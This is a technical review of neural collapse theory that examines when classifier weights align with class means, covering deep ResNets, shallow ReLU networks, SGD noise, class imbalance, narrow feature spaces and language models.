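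### Very deep residual networks and transformers

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) uses depth in another way. In a ResNet or transformer, each block adds a correction to its input. The networks in the paper also apply LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a feature vector's coordinates from each coordinate and then rescales the vector to a fixed length.

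A rough calculation shows why depth helps. If L blocks together turn the inputs into some chosen arrangement of features, each block has to make only about 1/L of the change. With one linear layer per block, the weights have size of order 1/L, so their squares add up to about L × 1/L² = 1/L. The penalty on these weights therefore goes to zero as the network gets deeper, whatever the arrangement, and the problem becomes a features model with features of fixed length and a penalty only on the classifier weights W.

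Súkeník and colleagues prove that the global optima of the deep network approach those of this model as L grows, and that at every optimum of the model, for cross-entropy and balanced classes, each feature vector points exactly along the weight vector of its class. LayerNorm fixes the length of the features, so it replaces the feature penalty in earlier theorems and rules out the stretched class means of the earlier examples, whose lengths differ.

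With two linear layers per block, however, each layer needs weights of order $1/\sqrt{L}$. Their squares add up to a constant, so the weight penalty doesn't vanish. For these blocks, the theorem requires the weight decay to go to zero as the depth grows.

The theorem assumes very little about the data. It does require identical inputs to have the same label, which is not true of natural text because the same opening words can have different continuations. In experiments on image data, deeper ResNets and vision transformers collapsed more, as predicted.

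Like the earlier results on optimal solutions, the theorem doesn't show that training finds the optimum. It also doesn't cover AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, so a deep transformer trained with AdamW could end up misaligned without contradicting the theorem.

### A shallow ReLU network without weight decay

In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) follow the whole training path of a small network with one hidden ReLU layer, trained by gradient flow on cross-entropy without weight decay. They assume that the data are "orthogonally separable", meaning that the dot product of any two inputs is positive if they belong to the same class and negative otherwise.

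Each hidden neuron has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights, and the output weights of all neurons together form the classifier W. Training starts from very small weights, with each neuron's two vectors equal in length. Gradient flow keeps the lengths equal even with a ReLU between the two vectors, because multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output.

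While the weights are tiny, they turn much faster than they grow. Each neuron's input weights turn toward the average input of one class, and its output weights turn toward that class's label minus the average label. After this phase, each neuron responds to a single class, so features of different classes are orthogonal.

The loss then splits into a separate problem for each class, and each problem is a linear network with two layers, because the ReLU is always on for the neurons of that class. Gradient flow on such a network maximises the margin, and the weights for class k approach

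$$\text{input weights: } s_k\,u_k\,g_k^T,\qquad \text{output weights: } s_k\,\tilde e_k\,g_k^T.$$

Here $u_k$ is the direction in input space that gives class k its largest margin, $\tilde e_k$ is the centred label scaled to length 1, and $g_k$ describes how class k is spread over the neurons. The alignment arises because $g_k$ appears in both formulas. The input weights make the features of class k point along $g_k$, and the output weights make the classifier use the same direction.

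The features within a class end up on one line, but their lengths can differ. If $\phi_k$ is the unit vector along that line, the classifier weights are, up to scale,

$$w_k=s_k\phi_k-\frac1C\sum_j s_j\phi_j.$$

Min and colleagues call this "projected self-duality" and say that it becomes self-duality when all the scales $s_k$ are equal. This is true of the directions $\phi_k$. For the actual class means, the within-class average of $u_k\cdot x$ must also be the same for every class, because it sets the length of the class mean.

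How far the weights can be from self-duality depends on the data. The squared scale $s_k^2$ is inversely proportional to $\gamma_k$, the largest margin that class k allows in input space. If all inputs of a class lie exactly at its margin, the class means have lengths proportional to $\sqrt{\gamma_k}$ and the cosine is

$$\rho=\frac{C}{\sqrt{\sum_k\gamma_k\,\sum_k 1/\gamma_k}}.$$

When one of three classes has twice the margin of the others, this gives 0.95, a distance of 0.32. A class that is easy to separate gets longer features and shorter weights. Subtracting the average weight vector doesn't help, because the weights already sum to zero.

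With more than two classes, the proof needs much cleaner data. For three classes with inputs of equal length, any two inputs of the same class must lie less than 35 degrees apart. Each neuron must also start out leaning toward one class. Min and colleagues think better proofs could drop both requirements. They trained the network on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, which nearly satisfy orthogonal separability once the average image is subtracted. The predicted pattern of features and weights appeared even without a balanced start.

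Of the four results, only this one derives alignment from the training path of a network that computes its own features, without a penalty or an assumption about the final state. It covers networks with one hidden layer trained on very simple data.

### Gradient noise against weight decay

Gradient flow has no randomness, whereas SGD uses small batches and takes steps of finite size. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, make this noise part of the explanation. They propose that in most layers the second moments of the representations, the weights and the gradients become proportional to each other. In the last layer, one of these relations is

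$$W^TW\propto \mathbb E[hh^T],$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over training examples.

Suppose each step uses one example. Let g be the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the scores, which for cross-entropy is the label vector minus the predicted probabilities. The step is $\Delta W=\eta(gh^T-\lambda W)$. If we ignore changes in h itself, the second moment of the scores z = Wh changes by

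$$\Delta(zz^T)\approx\eta\|h\|^2(gz^T+zg^T)-2\eta\lambda\,zz^T+\eta^2\|h\|^4gg^T.$$

The first term is learning. The second is weight decay, which contracts the scores. The third comes from the finite step size and can't be negative in any direction, so it expands the scores, and more so if the gradients are noisy. At the end of training, the average change should be zero, so the three terms should balance.

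The relation between weights and features comes from two more stationarity conditions.

1. The weights have stopped drifting, so the average of ΔW is zero and $\mathbb E[gh^T]=\lambda W$.
2. The matrix $W^TW$ has also stopped drifting. Its average change contains ΔW once in two terms, which vanish by the first condition, and twice in a third, so $\mathbb E[\Delta W^T\Delta W]=0$. Expanding this gives $\mathbb E[\|g\|^2hh^T]=\lambda^2W^TW$.
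3. A mean-field assumption replaces $\|g\|^2$ by its average over the examples, which leaves

$$W^TW=\frac{\mathbb E\|g\|^2}{\lambda^2}\,\mathbb E[hh^T].$$

The mean-field assumption is reasonable late in training, when symmetry makes the errors on all examples about equal, but it describes earlier stages poorly, when a few hard examples contribute most of the gradient.

Step 2 is a bigger problem. $\Delta W^T\Delta W$ is never negative in any direction, so its average is zero only if every step is zero. That would require $gh^T=\lambda W$ for every example, but $gh^T$ has rank one, and a classifier with three or more aligned weight vectors has rank at least two. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions together leave the updates with no variance, and give this as a main reason why the relations break down in practice.

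The collapsed optimum under weight decay shows the size of the error. With cross-entropy, the weights there are $(q/\lambda)M^T$, where $q$ is the probability of each wrong class, so $W^TW=(q^2C/\lambda^2)\,\mathbb E[hh^T]$. The squared norm of $g$ is $q^2C(C-1)$, so the constant in the noise formula is $C-1$ times too large. It is nine times too large for ten classes and correct only for two. The proportionality still holds there, but weight decay on both sides is enough to produce it without noise.

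### What the noise experiments support

Ziyin and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR10 and measured the correlation between the matrices' entries. The correlations passed 0.7 early in training and kept rising. In fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always improved the alignment. They also report power laws between the matrices in a transformer with 100 million parameters, but only some of the relations held in each layer.

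Most of these results don't distinguish the noise explanation from weight decay acting alone, because both predict better alignment with stronger decay. Batch size is a better test, since larger batches have less noise. In the fully connected networks, larger batches worsened alignment in early layers but improved it in late ones. This is hard to reconcile with noise as the main cause of alignment near the output, though it fits the acknowledgment that the conditions require updates without variance.

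Ziyin and colleagues also claim that their relations are equivalent to neural collapse in a classifier that fits its data. In their proof, they write self-duality as $W^TW=\sum_c\mu_c\mu_c^T$. This is a weaker property than the 2020 definition because it doesn't determine which weight vector belongs to which class. The identity for the penalised features model has the same limitation.

The missing pairing comes from the theorem's assumption that the network has learned the labels. This assumption requires the scores at each class mean to be a multiple of the label vector, so the score matrix is a multiple of the identity. The noise balance contributes only the proportional second moments, which together with this score matrix force $w_c\propto\mu_c$ for each class.

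The theorem also requires $\mathbb E[gg^T]$ to be a multiple of the identity. For cross-entropy this can't hold exactly, because the entries of g always sum to zero. In a collapsed network the matrix is a multiple of I − J/C. Ziyin and colleagues report that the assumption holds very well in their ResNet18, but their correlation measure doesn't change when a constant is added to all entries, so I − J/C gets the same perfect score as I.

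In a later paper, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive the effect of noise from a modified loss. It adds η/4 times the average squared gradient of a batch to the ordinary loss, and gradient flow on it follows SGD more closely. At any minimum of the modified loss, two layers i and j of a ReLU network satisfy

$$\eta\left(\mathbb E\|g_i\|^2-\mathbb E\|g_j\|^2\right)=4\lambda\left(\|W_i\|_F^2-\|W_j\|_F^2\right),$$

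where $g_i$ is here the batch gradient for the weights of layer i. Strong weight decay makes the weights equal in size, and strong noise makes the gradients equal in size.

This affects the argument from conserved imbalance. If a single mode has weight a and feature b, and the loss depends on their product, the squared gradients with respect to a and b are proportional to b² and a². Equal squared gradients then imply a² = b², so noise could remove an imbalance that gradient flow would preserve. However, the push toward balance fades as the gradients go to zero. The theorem for layers also compares only their total sizes, which the alignment distance ignores.

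### Do activation functions prevent alignment?

Xiao and colleagues claim that nonlinear activation functions generally prevent exact alignment (their Level 3) but not the weaker subspace alignment (their Level 2). If by exact alignment they meant self-duality, the claim would contradict the theorem for shallow ReLU networks.

Their argument uses a diagonal matrix D², whose entries for ReLU are the fractions of examples on which each neuron is active. Let P be the projection onto the span of the features. The obstruction is the commutator D²P − PD², which is zero only if D² maps that span into itself. A typical D² with distinct entries maps almost no subspace into itself.

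They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR10 and measured the Frobenius norm of the commutator:

| Network | Runs | Size of the commutator |
|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, linear | 5 | 0.000 |
| 10 layers, ReLU | 5 | 1.219 ± 0.334 |
| 50 layers, ReLU | 15 | 1.461 ± 0.075 |

The commutator must be zero for the linear network, because D² is the identity there. It is nonzero for the ReLU networks, but it is computed without the classifier weights W, so it can't measure whether the weights align with the class means.

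A small example with three equally large classes and four ReLU neurons shows that either property can hold without the other. Neuron c is active only for class c, and the fourth is always active, so the feature vectors are (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The centred class means form a simplex frame. If we set the weights equal to them, the alignment distance is 0 and the classifier labels every example correctly. But D² has the entries 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the commutator has size 0.41. If we remove the fourth neuron, D² is a multiple of the identity and the commutator is 0 for any choice of weights. Rotating the weights by 40 degrees within the plane of the class means then gives an alignment distance of 0.68, while the commutator stays 0.

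Level 3 also differs from self-duality. Xiao and colleagues define it by the singular vectors of the two sides, which must match one by one. In a simplex frame, all C−1 nonzero singular values are equal, so the singular vectors can be rotated freely within their span and aren't unique. Level 3 is therefore undefined in the state that neural collapse describes, which probably explains why they had to mark it as "degenerate" for every ResNet they tested.

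In a small vision transformer, where the singular values did differ, the Level 3 score for every activation function was within 0.07 of the value for random subspaces. A flaw in the score could produce this result. Before comparing the two sets of singular vectors, the score rotates the classifier's set by one factor from the singular value decomposition of their overlap matrix. If the two sets are identical, the overlap matrix is the identity, and that factor can be any rotation. Tiny deviations then determine the rotation, so a perfect match can score as badly as a random one.

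The alignment distance is a more direct test, and SGD has brought it close to zero in convolutional networks with nonlinear activations.

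## When do the weights and the means fail to align?

Most theorems that derive the alignment assume that the classes are equal in size, the feature space has enough dimensions for a simplex frame, each network output represents one class, and the network can fit every label. The weights and means can be misaligned when any of these assumptions is false, and the way they are misaligned helps distinguish between explanations of the alignment.

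### Classes of unequal size

When all classes have the same number of examples, the best scores are symmetric because swapping the names of two classes doesn't change the penalised loss. If class 1 has 50 examples and class 3 has 5, swapping their names does change the loss, so this symmetry argument no longer applies. Shuffling examples within a class still leaves the loss unchanged, so the features of each class still collapse to a point.

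Take four classes with 50, 50, 5 and 5 examples, cross-entropy, no bias, and penalties with $N\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}=1$. Solving for the optimum gives these scores:

| Score of | Example of a large class | Example of a small class |
|---|---|---|
| its own class | 2.37 | 1.58 |
| the other class of the same size | −1.19 | 0.08 |
| each class of the other size | −0.59 | −0.83 |

The score matrix isn't symmetric, because a large class's score on a small-class example is −0.83, while a small class's score on a large-class example is −0.59. The angle between the weight vector and the class mean is 6 degrees for the large classes and 16 degrees for the small ones.

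*Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) works out the limit in which the penalty vanishes, for data where some classes have R times as many examples as the rest. It solves the minimum-norm problem with both weights and features free. The optimal scores do not depend on R. Every example scores 1 − 1/C for its own class and −1/C for each other class, so at the level of classes WM = I − J/C.

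The scores are now symmetric again, with no negative eigenvalues, and yet the weights don't align. The other half of the argument breaks instead. Balance between weights and features says

$$W^TW=HH^T=\sum_c n_c\,m_cm_c^T,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of examples in class c. With equal classes the right side is a multiple of $MM^T$, and with unequal classes it isn't. Lengthening the mean of a class means lengthening all $n_c$ of its feature vectors, while lengthening its weight vector costs the same whatever the class size. Large classes therefore get long weight vectors and short means.

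For two large and two small classes with R = 10, the singular values are, up to one common scale for each column:

| Direction in feature space | Means | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| separates the two large classes | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| separates large classes from small ones | 0.65 | 1.53 |
| separates the two small classes | 1 | 1 |

Each weight value is the reciprocal of the mean value beside it, so W is the pseudo-inverse of M, as the theorems on fixed features require. Those theorems give the right weights once the means are known, but they don't explain why the means are lopsided, which follows from the balance identity.

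The angles depend on what we subtract from the class means. The 2020 definition subtracts the average over all examples. Thrampoulidis and colleagues subtract the average of the class means, which is the same only if every class has the same number of examples.

| Subtracted from the means | Angle, large classes | Angle, small classes | Alignment distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| average of the four class means | 8° | 22° | 0.47 |
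| average over all examples | 23° | 7° | 0.59 |

The average over all examples lies close to the means of the large classes, which hold 10 of every 11 examples, so subtracting it distorts those means the most. Subtracting the average of the class means also shows a misalignment, but it is larger in the small classes. With five large and five small classes, the angle between a class's weights and its mean is 5 degrees for the large classes and 15 degrees for the small ones at R = 10, and 6 and 36 degrees at R = 100. A paper that reports per-class cosines on unbalanced data should therefore specify which average was subtracted.

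Thrampoulidis and colleagues then trained ResNet18 and VGG13 on unbalanced versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 for 350 epochs, using SGD with momentum 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0005. They compared the shapes of W and M with the predicted geometry and with a simplex frame. The shapes moved toward the prediction during training and were consistently closer to it than to the simplex frame. The fit was worse for the means than for the weights, and it was worst at R = 100.

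They also ran SGD on the features model with no weight decay for 100,000 epochs. It moved slowly toward the same geometry, and more slowly for larger R. Training with weight decay and gradient descent without a penalty should therefore lead to the same misalignment in the long run. The two differ at finite penalties. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that with unequal classes and C > 2, no positive penalty gives exactly the limiting geometry, whereas with equal classes every penalty below the threshold s = 1 gives the simplex frame. The comparison of optimisers used balanced data, so it did not test the effect of class size.

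With squared error and no bias, the optimal weights and features form orthogonal vectors whose lengths depend on class size, according to *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*. In the features model, each weight vector points exactly along its raw class mean, and the ratio of its length to the mean's grows like $\sqrt{n_c}$. With two large and two small classes, R = 10 and a very weak penalty, the angle between each weight vector and its mean is zero, but the alignment distance between W and the raw means is 0.54. Because each class has its own direction, length can shift from its mean to its weight vector without turning either one. Under cross-entropy, the centred vectors sum to zero and share directions, so the same shift turns them.

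### Small classes that merge

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, found a more drastic failure. In their version of the features model, which caps the average squared lengths of weights and features instead of penalising them, the weight vectors of the small classes move closer together as R grows. Above a finite value of R, they become identical, and the network gives all small classes the same probability on every input. Fang and colleagues found this threshold numerically, but proved only that the vectors merge in the limit of infinite R.

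In the penalised model a threshold follows from a test that appeared earlier: a solution can improve by using a new direction only if the data gradient in that direction has a singular value above $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$. Suppose the small classes share one weight vector. Examples of large classes pull equally on all of them, so only the small-class examples can separate them, and their gradient has singular value $\sqrt{n_{\text{small}}}/N$. The small classes therefore stay merged if

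$$n_{\text{small}}\le N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H.$$

When the classes are equal in size, this condition becomes s ≥ 1, and the whole solution shrinks to zero. Wu and Papyan note that Hong and Ling characterised a threshold for merging in 2023. On CIFAR10 with five classes cut down and the same penalties as before ($\lambda_W=0.01$ and $\lambda_H=0.00001$), the small classes merge once they have 64 or fewer examples each (R = 78 at 64 examples).

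The threshold in the formula falls to zero with the penalty, so two results that seem to conflict are both right. Thrampoulidis and colleagues say that merging does not happen at a finite R if the penalty is small, and Fang and colleagues say that it does happen at a finite R.

Merging can preserve the alignment or destroy it, depending on its cause. If a finite penalty merges the small classes, their weights and means all lie along the one direction that separates small classes from large. The cosine between each small class's weight and its mean is then exactly 1, even though the network can't tell these classes apart. If the penalty goes to zero first and R then goes to infinity, the small-class weights merge while their means stay apart, and the angle between each weight and its mean approaches 90 degrees.

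Fang and colleagues looked for merging in VGG and ResNet networks trained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, with three, five or seven of the ten classes large. They trained with SGD for 350 epochs, using a weight decay of 0.0005. The angles between the small-class weight vectors fell to zero once R was large enough, and having more large classes made the merging worse. A merged network can't reach zero training error, so these runs never enter the terminal phase. Weight decay causes this failure. Without a penalty, gradient descent keeps lengthening the weights until even tiny classes are separated.

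### More classes than feature dimensions

If the features have fewer than C − 1 dimensions, a simplex frame doesn't fit, and we can ask whether alignment survives without it.

The weights and means do align for squared error and equally sized classes, by the theorems of Zhou and colleagues and of *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*. But alignment doesn't guarantee that the network can classify every example. With three classes and one dimension, for example, one optimal solution puts the class means at 1, −1 and 0, with weights proportional to them. The alignment distance is 0, but the third class has a zero weight vector, and its examples get the same score for every class.

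Cross-entropy in a narrow network leads to what Jiang and colleagues (2023) call softmax codes, arrangements with the largest possible margin for the number of dimensions. In two dimensions the code is a regular polygon. We can check the alignment there directly. Put C unit vectors at equal angles around a circle and use them as both weights and means. The gradient pushes the feature of class c along

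$$w_c-\sum_j p_jw_j.$$

The neighbours on either side have equal probabilities by mirror symmetry, so their sideways pulls cancel and the whole expression points along $w_c$. The same holds for the weights. The theorems on fixed features also give aligned weights for a polygon, because its two singular values are equal, which makes its pseudo-inverse a multiple of its transpose. So the real condition in those theorems is equal singular values. Only a simplex frame meets it when the centred means span C − 1 dimensions, but other shapes can meet it in fewer dimensions.

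In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod and colleagues find softmax codes even when the layers are wide enough for a simplex frame. They study free features followed by L square or wide linear layers, trained by gradient flow on cross-entropy without weight decay. The simplex frame is the best solution for L = 1, but it is only a local optimum for L = 2 with at least six classes, or for L = 3 or more with at least four.

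The reason is that a product of matrices with fixed norms is larger when the matrices have lower rank. If each of the L + 1 matrices has norm 1 and r equal nonzero singular values, each $1/\sqrt r$, the product has norm $r^{-L/2}$. For ten classes the simplex frame has r = 9 and a polygon has r = 2, so with L = 4 the polygon's scores are $(9/2)^2\approx 20$ times as large for the same weight norms. The polygon has worse angles between classes, but its larger scores more than make up for that.

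In runs with ten classes, the effective rank of the trained score matrix fell as L grew, and every rank-2 solution was an evenly spaced polygon. Random starting weights in wide layers pushed the rank up, which may be why ordinary networks rarely reach these low-rank solutions.

Balance between consecutive layers determines how closely the weights and means align. If the score matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues and has singular values $\sigma_i$, the last weight matrix has singular values $\sigma_i^{1/(L+1)}$, and the features entering it have $\sigma_i^{L/(L+1)}$. For a polygon, all the $\sigma_i$ are equal, so the weights and means align. Alignment is more sensitive to unequal singular values in deeper networks. For example, if two singular values are 4 and 1, the alignment distance is 0 for L = 1 but 0.27 for L = 3.

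This argument depends on the form of the scores. Garrod and colleagues prove that the polygon is optimal as L goes to infinity, but only among score matrices that are symmetric, have no negative eigenvalues, and come from features of equal length. They assume the symmetry required for alignment rather than deriving it.

### Language models

A language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary. It violates nearly every condition for neural collapse. It has far more classes than feature dimensions, token frequencies are very uneven, the same context can have different labels, and training usually stops after a few passes through the data.

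Wu and Papyan measured the four properties in transformers trained on TinyStories, simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated. The data contain 29,233 distinct tokens, with an average of about 16,000 examples each and a standard deviation of over 32,000. The models were variants of GPT-Neo, with 64 to 1,024 feature dimensions, 1 to 12 layers, and 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. Each trained for 1, 3 or 10 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005 or 0.1.

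The weights did not align with the class means. The average cosine between them rose with more epochs but showed no meaningful trend with width or depth. Across all models, it had a negligible relationship with validation loss. Wu and Papyan plot the cosines without giving their values, so we can't compare them with the angles above.

To separate alignment from model size, they trained 21 copies of one two-layer model with 768 dimensions, changing only the order of the data. Here the average cosine did predict validation loss, with an R² of 0.32 and a p-value of 0.006, which is significant even after correcting for the seven properties they tested. The variation of the cosines between tokens, which they had proposed as the better measure, explained none of the differences in loss among the copies. All 21 copies trained for a single epoch with weak weight decay, so the finding may not hold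 for larger or longer-trained models.

Conflicting labels, where the same input appears with different labels, are enough to break the alignment. Over half of the sequences in TinyStories begin "Once upon a time", and a comma comes next in about three quarters of those. If some other token occurs only after that phrase, its class mean is the feature vector of the phrase. A well-trained model has to give the comma a higher score there, so the other token's class mean scores higher with the comma's weight vector than with its own.

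The optimiser may be another cause. Wu and Papyan don't name theirs, but they adapted a standard Hugging Face training script that uses AdamW by default. AdamW leaves a shared vector in the weights even on balanced data. Because they centred the class means but not the weights, a shared vector would have lowered the cosines between the two. An earlier set of models trained without weight decay gave results very similar to those trained with a decay of 0.0005. This would be expected if they also kept the script's default learning rate of 0.00005, because a decoupled decay of 0.0005 would then shrink the initial weights by less than 1% over ten epochs. The stronger decay of 0.1 produced more pronounced collapse overall.

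The language models are therefore weak evidence against any of the accounts. The theorems on fixed features assume collapsed features, the max-margin results assume data the network can fit, and the comparison of optimisers used ten classes. Only the balance identity, $W^TW\propto HH^T$, covers this case, because it holds at any critical point of the penalised features model for any labels and any number of classes. The identity can hold even if every weight vector points away from its class mean, so a test would have to compare $W^TW$ with $HH^T$ and not use the cosines.

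### The bias term

With squared error, as the weight-decay theorems showed, a strong bias penalty turns the class means from a simplex frame into orthogonal vectors. The weights match these raw means, so they fail the 2020 test unless we centre the weights as well as the means. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (2026), trace the change to the labels, which average 1/C rather than zero. The network can produce this average with its biases or with a component that all weights and all features share, and it relies more on the shared component as the penalty shrinks the biases.

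Massion and colleagues show that every intermediate arrangement is a simplex frame plus one common vector, whose length sets the alignment distance. For ten classes and the penalties used before, the distance rises from 0.21 at a bias penalty of 0.5 to 0.27 at 1, and reaches 0.32 with no bias. The weight-decay account predicts each of these values.

With classes of equal size, cross-entropy has no such transition, because adding the same constant to all of an example's scores doesn't change the loss. Binary cross-entropy does change, because it treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (Li, Xiao and Shen, 2025) states that the optimum of binary cross-entropy also has aligned weights in a simplex frame, for any bias penalty.

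This can't be right for a very strong penalty if there are at least C feature dimensions. Without a bias, ten classes in a simplex frame give each example one high score and nine scores only slightly below zero, and those nine wrong classes add a lot to the loss. A shared component with opposite signs in the weights and the features reduces the penalised loss by pushing all the scores down. With the same penalties as before, the optimum then has an angle of 77 degrees between each weight vector and its raw class mean, even though every label is correct. The score matrix has a negative eigenvalue, a case that the argument for alignment excludes. Centring both the weights and the class means brings the angle back to zero. This calculation is consistent with the theorem of Li and colleagues when the bias is free or weakly penalised.

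### Labels in a different code

Massion and colleagues also vary the labels. They prove that, for squared error, multiplying every label vector by the same orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection of the C outputs) changes the optimal weights from W to QW and leaves the features unchanged. The loss is as low as before, but the rows of the weight matrix no longer point at the class means.

In the three-class example, rotating the labels by 40 degrees in the plane of the centred labels again gives a distance of 0.68. Q can also swap the labels of classes 2 and 3. The weight vector of output 2 then matches the mean of class 3, because output 2 now stands for class 3, so part of the failure is a matter of naming. After a general rotation, no output stands for a single class, so "the weight vector of class c" no longer has a meaning.

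The balance identity still holds, because it never depended on matching each weight vector to its own class. Massion and colleagues propose it as a weaker form of self-duality, in which weights match means up to a rotation or reflection. The weaker form is unnecessary for label smoothing if the bias is free, because after centring, smoothed labels are a scaled-down copy of the usual ones.
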